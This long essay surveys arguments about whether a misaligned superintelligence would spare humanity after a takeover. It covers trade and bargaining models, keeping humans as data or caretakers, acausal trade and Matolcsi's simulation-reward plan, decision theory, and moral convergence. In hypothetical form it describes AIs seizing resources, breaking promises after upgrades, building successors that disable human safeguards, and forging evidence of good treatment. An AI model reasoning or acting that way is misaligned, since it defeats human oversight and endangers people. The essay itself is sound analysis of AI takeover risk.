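Wages used to have a floor, because workers who couldn't buy food died and the shortage of labour raised wages again. AIs remove that floor if they can do the same work for less energy than a human body uses. Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that this needn't mean starvation, since people could live on dividends, welfare or charity. But these depend on property rights and goodwill, and people couldn't count on either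 after a takeover.

### Would people trade with ants?

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023) argues that the lack of trade has little to do with how weak ants are. Ants could clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase other insects off crops, or look for smoke inside walls. People can't get these services by force, because killing ants yields only dirt and crumbs.

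Grace guesses that $5 would be enough to hire a million ants, which eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar. From the speed at which meat ants strip a carcass, she calculates that a colony could carry off 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Light cleaning by humans costs around $35 an hour. People don't hire ants because they can't explain the deal to them. An AI could explain its offers to people, so the comparison between humans and ants fails on the point Grace considers most important.

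One critic replied that humans mostly don't trade even with the many animals they communicate with quite well. Lassie got biscuits, even though her films earned millions. When people want different behaviour from an animal, they breed a different animal, and when they find a better one they may let the old one die out. The critic's example is the Syrian wild ass, which was hard to tame and went extinct after riders had turned to horses. An AI that found people useful might likewise breed or engineer more convenient ones. Something human would survive, but perhaps not in a form that people would have chosen for their descendants.

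Another objection is that ants are valuable partners because people can't build reliable robots that small. A superintelligence could probably build robots better than people at every job it wanted done. Grace largely concedes this, writing that people may eventually be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us, but she expects us to have niche uses for a while. She also counts getting out of the way as a service. An AI that can tell people to move doesn't have to kill them to use a piece of land. That helps only if they have somewhere else to go, and a full industrial expansion might leave them nowhere.

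The debate then moved to mosquitoes. Someone proposed that both species would gain if people could trade stored blood for an end to biting. On this view, a failure to coordinate prevents the trade, and greater power alone gives people no reason to choose extermination, because new technology might make blood easier to supply as well as mosquitoes easier to kill. Brennan-Marquez argues similarly that a powerful, misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because greater capability makes a conflict easier to avoid as well as easier to win.

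This is a fair point about what it would take to kill humans, but it leaves out the resources that killing them would free. An AI would only have to exterminate humans once and could then use their land indefinitely, whereas peaceful coexistence would mean giving up that land every year. Mosquitoes take very little from us apart from blood, but humans use a large part of the Earth that an AI could use instead.

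### Humans as data

People might also be worth keeping for what an AI could learn from them. One version of this argument treats intelligence as the ability to compress the world into patterns. An AI trying to become more intelligent needs new material to compress, and human civilisation is the richest known source. For example, some pattern in human behaviour might one day help a paperclip-making AI defeat a rival that makes screwdrivers. The AI would watch from a distance and leave the Earth alone, since interference would spoil the data.

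This is a convergence argument because knowledge is useful for almost any goal, and recursive self-improvement seems to make an AI want more of it. But the argument holds only if people are a better source of knowledge than whatever the AI could replace them with.

A recording would preserve much of what humans know. The AI could copy every library, sequence every genome and perhaps scan every brain, losing only what people would have done afterwards. A faithful simulation of human society, if one is possible, could surprise the AI that runs it. Chess programs learned a great deal by playing against themselves, although the rules they started from contained the whole game. This weakens the defenders' argument that simulations can't replace what people would have done because an AI that runs one already has all the patterns in it.

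A small captive population would supply most of the remaining information. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate how common a trait is to within about one percentage point, and the other eight billion would add little precision. Large numbers matter more for studying rare individuals or the behaviour of a whole world economy. But the land needed to feed people grows in proportion to their number, while each additional person teaches the AI less than the one before. On this argument, the AI would have a reason to keep far fewer than eight billion people alive.

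An AI that kept humans captive because they were useful might still mistreat them. *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* imagines an AI that wants only to learn and grow, and predicts that it would protect people from nuclear war and engineered viruses because it benefits from their diversity and creativity. The essay compares this to farming, in which humans breed and feed the animals they eat. One reply describes how farming treats battery hens and male chicks, which are killed at birth because they can't lay eggs. Another commenter argues that a curious AI would soon run out of things to learn about contented people and might start putting them in new and terrible situations. An AI that values complexity might also learn more from organisms it had designed itself, in which case it wouldn't need to keep humans.

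### Humans as a repair crew

Humans can survive some disasters that destroy electronics. A severe solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse could disable computers and robots over a wide area without harming the people there. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous A. Nobody suggests that a superintelligence might keep humans as caretakers in case this happens. Humans can improvise, heal from injuries and learn without instruction. If they depended on the AI for food and comfort, they would have their own reasons to restart it.

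This job needs working hands, so no recording could do it, but robots could. An AI could switch some off, store them with spare parts in shielded vaults deep underground, and have them start up when the signal from the surface stopped. The writer A. Nobody admits that an AI could almost certainly design such systems, and that people would at best be an additional backup. Their value as a backup lies in the small chance that every other precaution fails and people still succeed.

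The caretakers might well fail. After many rounds of self-improvement, the AI's machines would be too complex for them to understand, although they might manage to replace a standard part or press a switch. If those machines also grew and delivered all their food, the disaster that stopped the machines would leave the caretakers hungry. A sensible AI would therefore have to give them their own farms, tools and training, which would make them more useful as caretakers but also more able to rebel or build a rival.

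The writer A. Nobody expects the AI to deal with that risk by keeping as few people as possible, controlling their reproduction and raising them to want nothing else. He doubts that even this would satisfy an AI that treats any threat as intolerable. Dependence on human repair therefore gives a superintelligence a reason to keep at most a few thousand caretakers alive. It might also influence which AIs spread in the first place, but that is an argument about selection.

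### A deal instead of a war

An AI could do better by leaving people alive even if they produced nothing for it, because fighting them would use up resources. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett doubts that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects misaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property. He argues that in economists' models of war, the two sides don't need to care about each other to avoid fighting. Firms and countries with conflicting goals usually bargain, because a war would destroy part of what they both want.

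The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the standard model to AI. In the model that Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses, each side can accept a share of the available resources or fight for all of them. If the AI wins with probability *p*, and the war uses up a share *c* of the resources on its side, fighting is worth *p* − *c* to it. It will reject any deal that leaves it with less, so people can get at most

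1 − *p* + *c*

People can hold out for half of everything when *p* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.1, but for at most 1.1% when *p* is 0.99 and *c* is 0.001. Self-improvement raises *p* and lowers *c*, so the same reasoning that predicts a deal also predicts steadily worse terms for people. Goldstein limits the model to AIs of roughly human-level power. He notes that it doesn't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the cost of a conflict shrinks as the difference in power grows.

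A small share of the reachable universe might still be generous. *Agenda*, a proposal for ways to trade with partly misaligned AIs, describes a case in which an AI demands 99.9% of the reachable universe and offers people the rest. On the earlier estimate of 4 billion reachable galaxies, people would get about 4 million. *Agenda* presents this as far better than a fight that people would almost certainly lose, but also as a sign that alignment has already failed catastrophically.

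Leaving people the same share of the Earth would be a disaster. A tenth of one percent of the world's land is roughly the area of Bangladesh. At Bangladesh's density of about 1,300 people per square kilometre, it would hold fewer than 200 million people. Fitting all eight billion at that density would take about 4% of the land, and farming already uses about a third. An AI with plans for the universe would also want the Earth's resources most at the beginning, when they determine how fast it can expand. It might therefore be willing to promise people distant galaxies but refuse them the farmland they would need to survive until they could use those galaxies.

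Barnett accepts that a settlement isn't certain. He has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5%, if AI that transforms the economy arrives this century. Goldstein is more pessimistic about bargaining. One danger is that the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI is 99% sure of victory and people think they have an even chance, no division will satisfy both unless their combined losses from war would equal at least 49% of the value of what they are fighting over. Such disagreement is likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. A convincing demonstration of the AI's strength might do a lot of damage or reveal methods it would rather keep secret.

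Goldstein also thinks the two sides would struggle to agree on limits to a war, because an AI may have no cities or civilians of its own to protect. The problem most closely connected with self-improvement is a *power shift*. Keeping a promise to leave people the farmland may be in the AI's interest today but against its interest after the next upgrade. People who expect this have a reason to fight while they still can. Goldstein therefore proposes a cap on increases in AI capabilities.

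Another possible remedy is to give people a way to punish a broken promise, such as a device that would destroy resources the AI needs. This would restore the conditions of Thompson's first game, in which the AI trades because people can make stealing worse for it than trading. But the device would also have to work against every successor, and an AI that had agreed to it would gain a great deal by designing a successor that could disable the device.

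## The case that an AI would spare humans because of other civilisations or simulators

People can hold an AI to a bargain only while they can punish it for cheating, and each round of self-improvement makes that harder. But others might still be able to punish it. An AI that spreads through space could meet aliens, or AIs that aliens built, and some of them might treat it worse if it had killed its makers. It might also be in a simulation whose owners are watching how it treats people. An AI that takes either possibility seriously has a reason to keep humans alive, even if it doesn't care about them and they produce nothing it wants.

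The reason applies to almost any goal, since a war with aliens would interfere with proving theorems as much as with making paperclips. The aliens and simulators don't have to exist, as long as the AI can't rule them out.

### Preserving progenitors

One name for this policy is "preserve progenitors". The argument for it often starts from the "grabby aliens" model of the economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues. In this model, some civilisations expand through space very fast, but they are so rare and so young that the light from their expansion hasn't reached us. Humanity would be early, and an AI from Earth could expect to meet other civilisations, perhaps within hundreds of millions of years. The model relies on disputed assumptions about how typical humans are among observers, but an AI could prepare for such a meeting even if it thought the model was probably wrong.

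An alien AI might be loyal to the species that built it, and might regard any AI that had killed its own makers as dangerous. It could refuse to trade with such an AI, keep it out of alliances or attack it. Living humans would be evidence that the AI from Earth can restrain itself towards weaker beings. That AI also has a reason to spare humans while it is unsure whether they matter, because it can still kill them later but can't reverse their extinction.

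Keeping humans alive would take few resources, which makes an AI more likely to do it but also makes their survival weak evidence that the AI is honest. Even an AI that planned to betray every alien it met would give up a billionth of its resources for a good reputation. Observers might learn more from the absence of humans, because they would have doubts about an AI that wouldn't make even so small a sacrifice. To give better evidence of its honesty, the AI would have to be much more generous, for example by giving humans many star systems.

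Aliens might also not care how an AI treats humans. Countries occasionally object to how other countries treat animals. Australia, for example, has opposed Japanese whaling and protested about the treatment of its exported livestock in Indonesian slaughterhouses. But such disputes are usually minor matters between governments, and what the animals would want has little influence on the outcome.

### What different decision theories recommend

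How far an AI should take this into account depends on its *decision theory*, its rule for choosing between actions when it is uncertain. Philosophers use Newcomb's problem to compare these rules. You may take box A alone or both box A and box B. Box B contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in box A if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

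*Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best expected results, holding fixed whatever you can't influence. The million is already in box A or it isn't, so you take both boxes. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action with the best prospects, assuming you perform it (Isaacs and Levinstein 2023, *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*). People who take only box A usually find the million, so you take only box A.

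*Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, treats a choice as the output of a procedure that may be running in several places, including the predictor's model of you. In *notes on can you control the past*, Soares distinguishes a person from the person's decision algorithm. The predictor's calculation may have included your way of solving a simple problem, even though it did not include you. If that procedure outputs "take one box", the predictor will probably have put the million in that box. With these sums, taking one box is the better choice as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

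An AI that follows causal decision theory would spare humans only if doing so might cause something it wanted. Aliens it could physically meet or simulators who could reward it could give it such a reason, but beings in a universe it can never affect could not. Evidential decision theory could favour sparing or killing humans, depending on whether AIs that spare their makers or ruthless AIs tend to prosper, because the AI would treat its choice as evidence about its own future.

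The argument is strongest for an AI that uses functional decision theory. Such an AI regards its decision as shared with every other AI that runs the same procedure. In some encounters it would be the weaker party, facing a stronger AI that reasons as it does. By adopting a policy of sparing the weak, it would in effect choose that policy for the stronger AI too. This can matter to it even if the two never communicate.

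But functional decision theory doesn't make an AI kind. In a 2022 essay, Soares argued that a paperclip-maker cooperates only when doing so gets it more paperclips. He imagines it playing a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The rock will cooperate whatever the AI does, so the AI betrays it. People who build a superintelligence but can't tell whether it will treat them well are in the rock's position. The AI would cooperate with the rock if it expected most of the wealth and power it encountered to belong to agents who punish those who betray rocks, but Soares doubts that such agents are common.

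A serious problem for the preserve-progenitors argument is that the AI could adopt a policy of sparing only those able to predict its behaviour and respond to it, rather than all weaker beings or none. Two superintelligences could use this policy to protect themselves from each other without protecting humans.

It is also unclear whether recursive self-improvement would produce an AI that uses functional decision theory. The theory is controversial among philosophers. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal says their account is wrong. Competition might not favour the theory either. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that an agent can maximise expected utility by such a theory's own standard without acquiring more resources than its rivals.

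An AI that started with causal decision theory might change it when it rewrote itself, because it can benefit when others predict that it will cooperate. But it would have reason to cooperate only with those who based their predictions on the rewritten version, because it can't influence predictions that others made earlier.

### Matolcsi's ten planets

*Acausal trade* is cooperation between agents who can't communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. The buyers would be humans in worlds where they aligned AI, and the sellers would be misaligned AIs in worlds where humans failed. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so both kinds of world may exist.

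Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007 and turns it into a concrete plan. If humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe, it then uses a small fraction of its resources to simulate many civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations must be good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over its world. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, humanity can use real planets with fake stars around them.

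When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. To pass the test, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite itself to let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only to stop them from wiping themselves out. An AI that passes receives ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails can expect at best a server to run on.

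An AI that has just taken over the real Earth can't tell whether it is being tested. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, sparing humans loses it one planet in reality and gains it ten in a simulation. Let *x* be the probability it assigns to being in such a simulation. Sparing humans is the better choice when

10*x* > 1 − *x*

or when *x* is above 1/11, about 9%. Matolcsi expects the AI's estimate to be higher than that, because a successful civilisation could create many more simulated AIs in this position than there are real ones.

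The AI has to rewrite itself before it becomes much more intelligent and before it tests whether its world is real. Afterwards it is free to improve itself and conquer the rest of the universe. As it expands, it will become more confident that its world is real, since few simulators would bother to create so much of a universe, but by then it can no longer go back on its commitment.

The plan therefore depends on goal preservation, because an AI that can't reliably control its successors' goals can't promise a billion years of good behaviour. Matolcsi acknowledges that the AI would basically have to solve alignment, and he would give it as long as it needs. He thinks a sensible AI would want to solve alignment before building smarter successors anyway, but an AI in a hurry might not wait.

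The AI's reward would depend on how well it treated people. Matolcsi would deduct from it for each person the AI killed during the takeover. He would give only two planets if the AI kept just part of the population alive and free, or if it destroyed everyone's bodies but kept them as conscious uploads. He would add ten more planets for improvements to the Earth that the simulators approved of and its inhabitants didn't really mind.

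He would ask more of an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish a limited task. Such an AI has little use for a whole universe, so he would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans. He would give it a 50% chance of survival if it only spared humans, and at most 25% if it harmed them unnecessarily.

The plan has weaknesses that no reward would remove. An AI racing to take over might still use nuclear weapons, since losing part of a ten-planet reward matters little compared with winning a universe. It might dismiss simulation arguments, as many shrewd people do. Or it might want to do something so terrible with its ten planets that no decent civilisation would give it the planets, though Matolcsi hopes the two sides could often find an acceptable substitute.

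### What Soares had already rejected

In 2022 Soares argued against several ways of using simulations to win concessions from an AI, including keeping it unsure whether it had left a human-built simulation. He thought it would easily recognise reality, for instance because only the real world would contain enough computing power to solve certain very hard problems. The real stock market's response to its trades might also be too hard to fake without simulating many human brains. Matolcsi agrees that people can't now build a simulation that would fool such an AI, but the simulators in his argument are their descendants, who would have superintelligent help and could tamper with the AI's senses and even its reasoning.

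Soares also considered people who ask for half the universe and promise to use it to simulate and reward the AI. If they return 1%, the AI ends up with 51% by agreeing and 100% by refusing, so it refuses. Matolcsi avoids this problem by asking for one planet and offering ten from worlds where humans have already won.

Another plan was to run many copies of the AI and make those that betrayed humans suffer. Soares replied that an AI using functional decision theory would ignore the threat, because agents who give in to threats receive more of them. Matolcsi also rejects the plan, mainly on moral grounds. He wants every AI that people simulate to be glad to exist, even if it fails the test.

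Soares's most relevant objection to Matolcsi's plan is that nobody knows what simulators would reward. He says they might give extra resources to an AI that was good at achieving its own goals, or to one that filled the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that humanity's descendants have an obvious interest in simulating the moment when people built powerful AI, and would want people to survive it. He thinks they have at least as much reason to simulate it as a misaligned AI does.

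A commenter on Matolcsi's post imagines how an AI might exploit that interest. After killing everyone, it could simulate its own early days many times and reward the copies that ignored humans. If humans had never had much chance of winning, the AI would control far more of the possible worlds than they did, and could offer larger rewards. Matolcsi replies that most of the resources would go to the reward, not the simulation. Some humans would give ten planets to save one inhabited planet, but an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would lose by making the same trade.

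Soares thinks that an AI that cares about the world beyond its own senses would be swayed only by how much it is offered for sparing humans, not by the number of simulations. Matolcsi accepts this for an ideal reasoner, but he would still run the simulations because the first AI to take over might use something like causal decision theory. Such an AI would have no interest in trading with another universe, but it could still want to please simulators who might be watching it.

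### Could the survivors afford it?

The trade also needs enough worlds in which humans succeed. Soares argued that a 20% chance of solving alignment doesn't imply that people succeed in a fifth of the branches that lead from here. The 20% may express uncertainty about whether the problem is too hard for our civilisation, and if it is, humans will fail in nearly every branch. If success required 75 independent quantum events, each with even odds, to all go the right way, humans would survive in only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the branches, or about one in 4 × 10²². Soares calculated that the survivors couldn't buy even one star for the others with everything they owned.

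Matolcsi and a commenter replied with the example of Soares's own career. Quantum chance affects who is born. If the probability of an AI takeover would have been even one in ten billion higher without Soares, then a small quantum difference decades ago could have changed humanity's chances by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Matolcsi argued that if Soares's work made less than a one-in-ten-billion difference, he would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria.

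Soares replied that he works for the sake of worlds where success is still possible, and that these may not be the worlds where people die. But he agreed that many more branches survive if you go back fifty years, since different people would have been born. He thought 75 changes in the last few years before a disaster would probably not be enough, though he hadn't considered it in detail.

People in a branch that separated from ours last year would remember us and want to help, but if we die, most of them probably die as well. A branch that separated a century ago might be more likely to survive, but its people would have many more lost civilisations to rescue and would struggle to tell which ones had existed and which only could have. Humans would also have to compete with other bidders for the AI's resources. Soares imagines another AI offering two planets of paperclips in exchange for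 one planet of staples.

Matolcsi proposed a bet on the dispute, and while they were working out the terms, Soares withdrew part of his argument. He accepted that survivors wouldn't have to guess which civilisations had existed, because they could watch their own region of space for a species about to build a misaligned AI and use that AI for the test. AIs would have reason to accept the offer as long as they couldn't tell which of them were being tested, because together they would end up with more resources.

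Soares still thought that the plan amounted to a *sale to local aliens*. The buyers don't need a simulation, because they can approach the AI directly, buy its makers for one star, and give the makers a second star. An AI that expects such buyers has a reason to keep its makers, or at least copies of them. Soares accepts that a non-negligible share of the buyers would be honouring a bargain between civilisations. But others might want humans for their own purposes, so he expects any future we got this way to be weird rather than nice.

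Even survivors able to make the trade might prefer to keep their planets. Soares guessed that one big universe is more than twice as enjoyable as two small ones, because people have more fun together. Matolcsi concedes that someone who wants the greatest total happiness should refuse to give up ten planets to save one. He relies on people like himself, who would make the sacrifice because they don't want their friends and their friends' children to die.

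That motive may not last, because Matolcsi will have nothing to fear from an AI takeover once he is safe. One commenter compares his promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replies that a rich adult probably would honour a solemn promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on them. Another commenter thinks certainty is unnecessary, because a young AI wouldn't know whether Matolcsi would keep his promise and might put the chance at 50%.

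Greenblatt makes a similar point in Redwood Research's notes. Even if almost everyone with power elsewhere has better uses for their resources, a tiny fraction of them could be enough to save humans here. The commenter who doubted Greenblatt's 85% put the probability of rescue by humans in other branches at only about 1%, and of any rescue involving aliens at 5–10%. He thinks ordinary benevolence wouldn't be enough, and that the aliens would have to mind the loss of humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it.

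### When a small chance is enough

An illustration with invented probabilities shows how little the AI needs to believe. Let *c* be the share of its resources that it gives up by sparing humans, *p* the chance that some observer will reward it for this, and *s* the share of its resources that it would gain. Sparing humans pays if

*p* × *s* > *c*

If *p* and *s* are both 1 in 10,000, the expected gain is 10⁻⁸. If *c* is 10⁻⁹, Greenblatt's figure, the AI expects to gain ten times what it gives up.

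The margin could be narrower. Matolcsi considers an AI that has to delay its expansion by a year. Using an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, he puts the AI's loss from the expansion of the universe at about one part in 5 billion. But if aliens are spreading towards Earth from 100 million light years away, it could lose up to one part in 100 million (10⁻⁸), so the AI in the example would only just break even. Matolcsi would offer such an AI a larger reward.

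Observers might also reward ruthlessness. Simulators could be looking for the most effective agent, or an alien AI might prefer an ally that wastes nothing on its makers. Let *q* be the chance that an observer gives the AI the same reward *s* for killing humans. Sparing them now pays only if

(*p* − *q*) × *s* > *c*

The table keeps *p* and *s* at 1 in 10,000 and *c* at a billionth.

| Chance that ruthlessness is rewarded (*q*) | Expected gain from sparing humans | Better choice for the AI |
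| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 billionths | Spare |
| 5 in 100,000 | 5 billionths | Spare |
| 9 in 100,000 | 1 billionth | Neither |
| 10 in 100,000 | 0 | Kill |
| 11 in 100,000 | −1 billionth | Kill |

Sparing humans is worth a small sacrifice to the AI only if it thinks observers are more likely to reward mercy than ruthlessness. There is some reason to expect this. Any species that evolved and might build AI would want AIs to spare their makers, whereas few beings would gain from rewarding an AI for killing a species they had never met. But nobody knows how large the difference is, and an AI that learned a lot about its neighbours might find that they were more likely to reward ruthlessness.

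An AI that can't tell whether *p* or *q* is larger has a reason to wait, because it can kill humans after finding out but can't bring them back. Waiting protects people only until the AI finds out, which could happen sooner if recursive self-improvement gives it better telescopes, physics and models of other minds. Matolcsi's plan is unusual because the AI would bind itself while it is still ignorant.

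### What would count as sparing humans

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs may not need a reputation to trust one another. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could understand them, or jointly build a new AI that both trusted. An alien AI could then judge the AI from Earth directly, regardless of what had happened to humans.

One reply is that letting a stranger examine your mind is dangerous when the stranger may be more advanced than you, because it could find weaknesses to exploit and show you a fake mind in return. An AI can present living humans as evidence without exposing its own mind. But they are evidence only of how it treats beings who are no threat to it, which may indicate little about how it would treat a rival. A better reply is that the AI must decide what to do with humans long before it knows whether inspection will work, so keeping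 them alive may still be a sensible precaution.

An AI might instead fake the evidence that it had treated humans well. It could alter people's brains so that they smiled for visitors, or kill everyone and forge records of a happy civilisation. If aliens expected forgeries, they would ignore such evidence, and the AI would gain nothing by keeping real humans. An honest AI could invite inspectors and leave records that were hard to forge, but aliens millions of light years away would have trouble checking them. Simulators don't have this problem, because they can examine everything in a world they are running. Faking is therefore a strong objection to the argument from aliens, but it does little to weaken Matolcsi's plan, which relies on simulators.

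Even an observer who checked carefully might accept very little from the AI. Soares thinks an AI that killed everyone might first scan people's brains and keep the scans in case aliens wanted to buy them. Friendly buyers might revive the people and give them somewhere to live. Storing scans would presumably take even less of the AI's resources than running uploads. Survivors elsewhere might not pay the AI at all. Soares suggests they could simulate the dead themselves.

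The exchange Matolcsi describes accounts for this. An AI that kept only uploads would receive two planets instead of ten, so it would lose eight planets to save one. Aliens who wanted humans as specimens might offer as much for scans as for a living population. Some might even reward an AI for harming people. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt mentions that someone could threaten humans to pressure those who care about them. He considers this unlikely, but expects that carrying out such a threat would probably leave the humans worse off than dead.

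## The case that greater intelligence brings moral concern or inactivity

An AI that spares people to impress aliens or simulators keeps its original goals. Two other arguments for human survival depend on self-improvement changing an AI's goals. In the first, an AI that becomes intelligent enough will see that killing people is wrong and stop wanting to do it. In the second, an AI that can rewrite itself will give itself a perfect score and then do nothing. Both contradict the thesis that an AI will preserve its goals, and most versions of the first also contradict the orthogonality thesis.

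### From moral truth to moral behaviour

The strongest argument for moral convergence combines three philosophical claims. The first, *moral realism*, is that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. The second is that a good enough reasoner can discover them. The third, a strong form of *moral internalism*, is that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If all three are true, a superintelligence will know what morality requires and want to do it. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, credits this argument to Olle Häggström, who published it in 2018.

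David Chalmers discussed a similar idea in 2010. Kant thought that a fully rational agent would also be moral. If he was right, and if greater intelligence makes an agent more rational, an intelligence explosion would also be an explosion of morality. This would not follow if, as Hume thought, reason only serves the desires an agent already has. Bostrom, who named the orthogonality thesis, accepts part of the argument. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he wrote that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at moral thinking.

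The premises are fairly popular among specialists. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold only the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or rational in practical matters, and a superintelligence might be neither.

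Dung argues that strong internalism offers no protection even if it is true. Strong internalists usually accept that there can be *amoralists*, people who understand morality very well but don't care about it. An example is a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice but feels no urge to follow it. Strong internalists only deny that she makes a genuine moral judgement when she says "I ought to keep my promise", because she isn't motivated to keep it. Strong internalism therefore doesn't rule out a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It only implies that the superintelligence didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

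*The Superwisdom Thesis*, an online forum post, has the same weakness. It defines intelligence to include the ability to recognise objective value, so an AI without this ability would count only as a very powerful optimiser. But people would have as much to fear from such an optimiser as from a superintelligence.

### Why an AI might not reconsider its goals

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, so an AI that surpasses humans at everything should be able to do so too. They think the argument that AI could cause human extinction uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that AI will surpass humans refers to intelligence of every kind, while the premise that such an AI could have any goal refers only to skill at reaching goals.

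Dung replies that an AI could be able to reconsider its goals without having any motive to change them. A paperclip-making AI might work out that paperclips are not worth a single human life. But if it only wants paperclips, it has no reason to act on that conclusion, and it has a strong reason not to become an AI that would. He allows that in a few special situations an AI could serve its goal by changing it.

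But people do revise their goals, sometimes after reading philosophy. Dung suggests that an AI's final goal may resemble a basic human drive, such as the need for air, which nobody gives up after reflection. He also suggests that humans and AIs may differ, because training often sets an AI's goals independently of how well it reasons. The comparison with the need for air is doubtful. Reflection can overrule even strong drives, as when monks give up sex or hunger strikers refuse food, although perhaps only because they have stronger motives.

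Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, questions whether a superintelligence would start with a fixed goal. Goals that are good for people are probably too complex to write down in advance, so an AI would have to learn them. Petersen argues that an AI that learns its final goals has to reason about what they should be, and that this reasoning might naturally become ethical because the AI would also see that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's.

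Self-improvement makes Petersen's idea easier to understand. An AI planning its next version must consider what a somewhat different mind will want. If it gives weight to that mind's wishes, it may find it arbitrary to ignore everyone else's. But it doesn't have to treat everyone alike just because no sharp line separates its future versions from other minds. Parents know that they are distantly related to every stranger, and they still feed their own children first. Petersen's argument also covers only an AI that is still learning what to want, and the paperclip-maker of the default argument has already finished learning this.

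The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. He cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, developers might be unable to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its intelligence. Dung answers that a system could have moral ability without moral motivation. But he also says that evidence that acquiring certain abilities requires particular final goals would undermine the orthogonality thesis.

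Existing systems provide little such evidence. Developers can train a large model to maximise something as trivial as a video-game score, and some game-playing AIs have learned to circle endlessly because this earns points. Dung leaves open whether an AI that has to master a wide range of difficult real-world tasks could also have such trivial goals. He is also unsure what would count as the final goal of a system trained mainly by other methods, such as predicting text.

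### Intelligence and kindness in practice

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who once headed research at the organisation that became MIRI, makes an argument that doesn't depend on objective moral truths. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he accepts that an arbitrarily intelligent mind could in theory have arbitrarily stupid values, but denies that this is likely in practice. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and humans extend compassion to more kinds of creature than other mammals do. Goertzel expects a self-improving AI to develop in the same direction, towards nuance and the ability to form relationships, and away from obsession with a single goal.

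The comparison between species is weak evidence. Mammals feed their young with milk, so evolution would have favored caring in them whether or not they were clever. Octopuses are intelligent too, but they live mostly alone and sometimes eat one another. Humans, the most intelligent species in Goertzel's comparison, run slaughterhouses. In an online summary of his paper, Dung mentions a related observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Some did, including the Nobel laureates Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark. Many others were Jewish or had Jewish colleagues and relatives, so they had reasons to oppose the Nazis that were unrelated to their intelligence.

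Goertzel doesn't expect kindness to appear automatically. He wants developers to choose designs that favour compassion and self-reflection, to share control of AI widely, and to give early systems beneficial work in fields such as medicine and education. He admits that this advice on raising our "mind children", as he calls them, guarantees nothing. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered whether a highly intelligent AI might find benevolence useful, keep a benevolent disposition it already had, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that none of these was likely to be enough unless somebody deliberately designed the AI to be benevolent.

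### Could a superintelligence have only one goal?

A more radical objection to the paperclip-maker is that no mind could be both so single-minded and so capable. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, bases this on the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant to a decision. With about 30 possible moves at each turn, a 60-turn chess game could follow 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer with a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, and no computer could score every possibility in either case.

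Animals cope because evolution has given them many separate mechanisms that pick out what matters. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, and pain warns it of injury. No central calculation adds these signals into one score, and they often conflict. Heylighen regards the conflict as useful because it keeps an animal from pursuing any one motive to extremes and lets it change its plan when circumstances change.

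Heylighen thinks language models avoid the frame problem in a similar way, by absorbing human values along with human knowledge. If you ask a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will look for sensible methods and almost certainly won't propose human flesh as a raw material. He therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis for these models. He also rejects instrumental convergence, because nobody could finish a plan to remove all obstacles. The obstacles would include termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds, and each remedy would create new problems.

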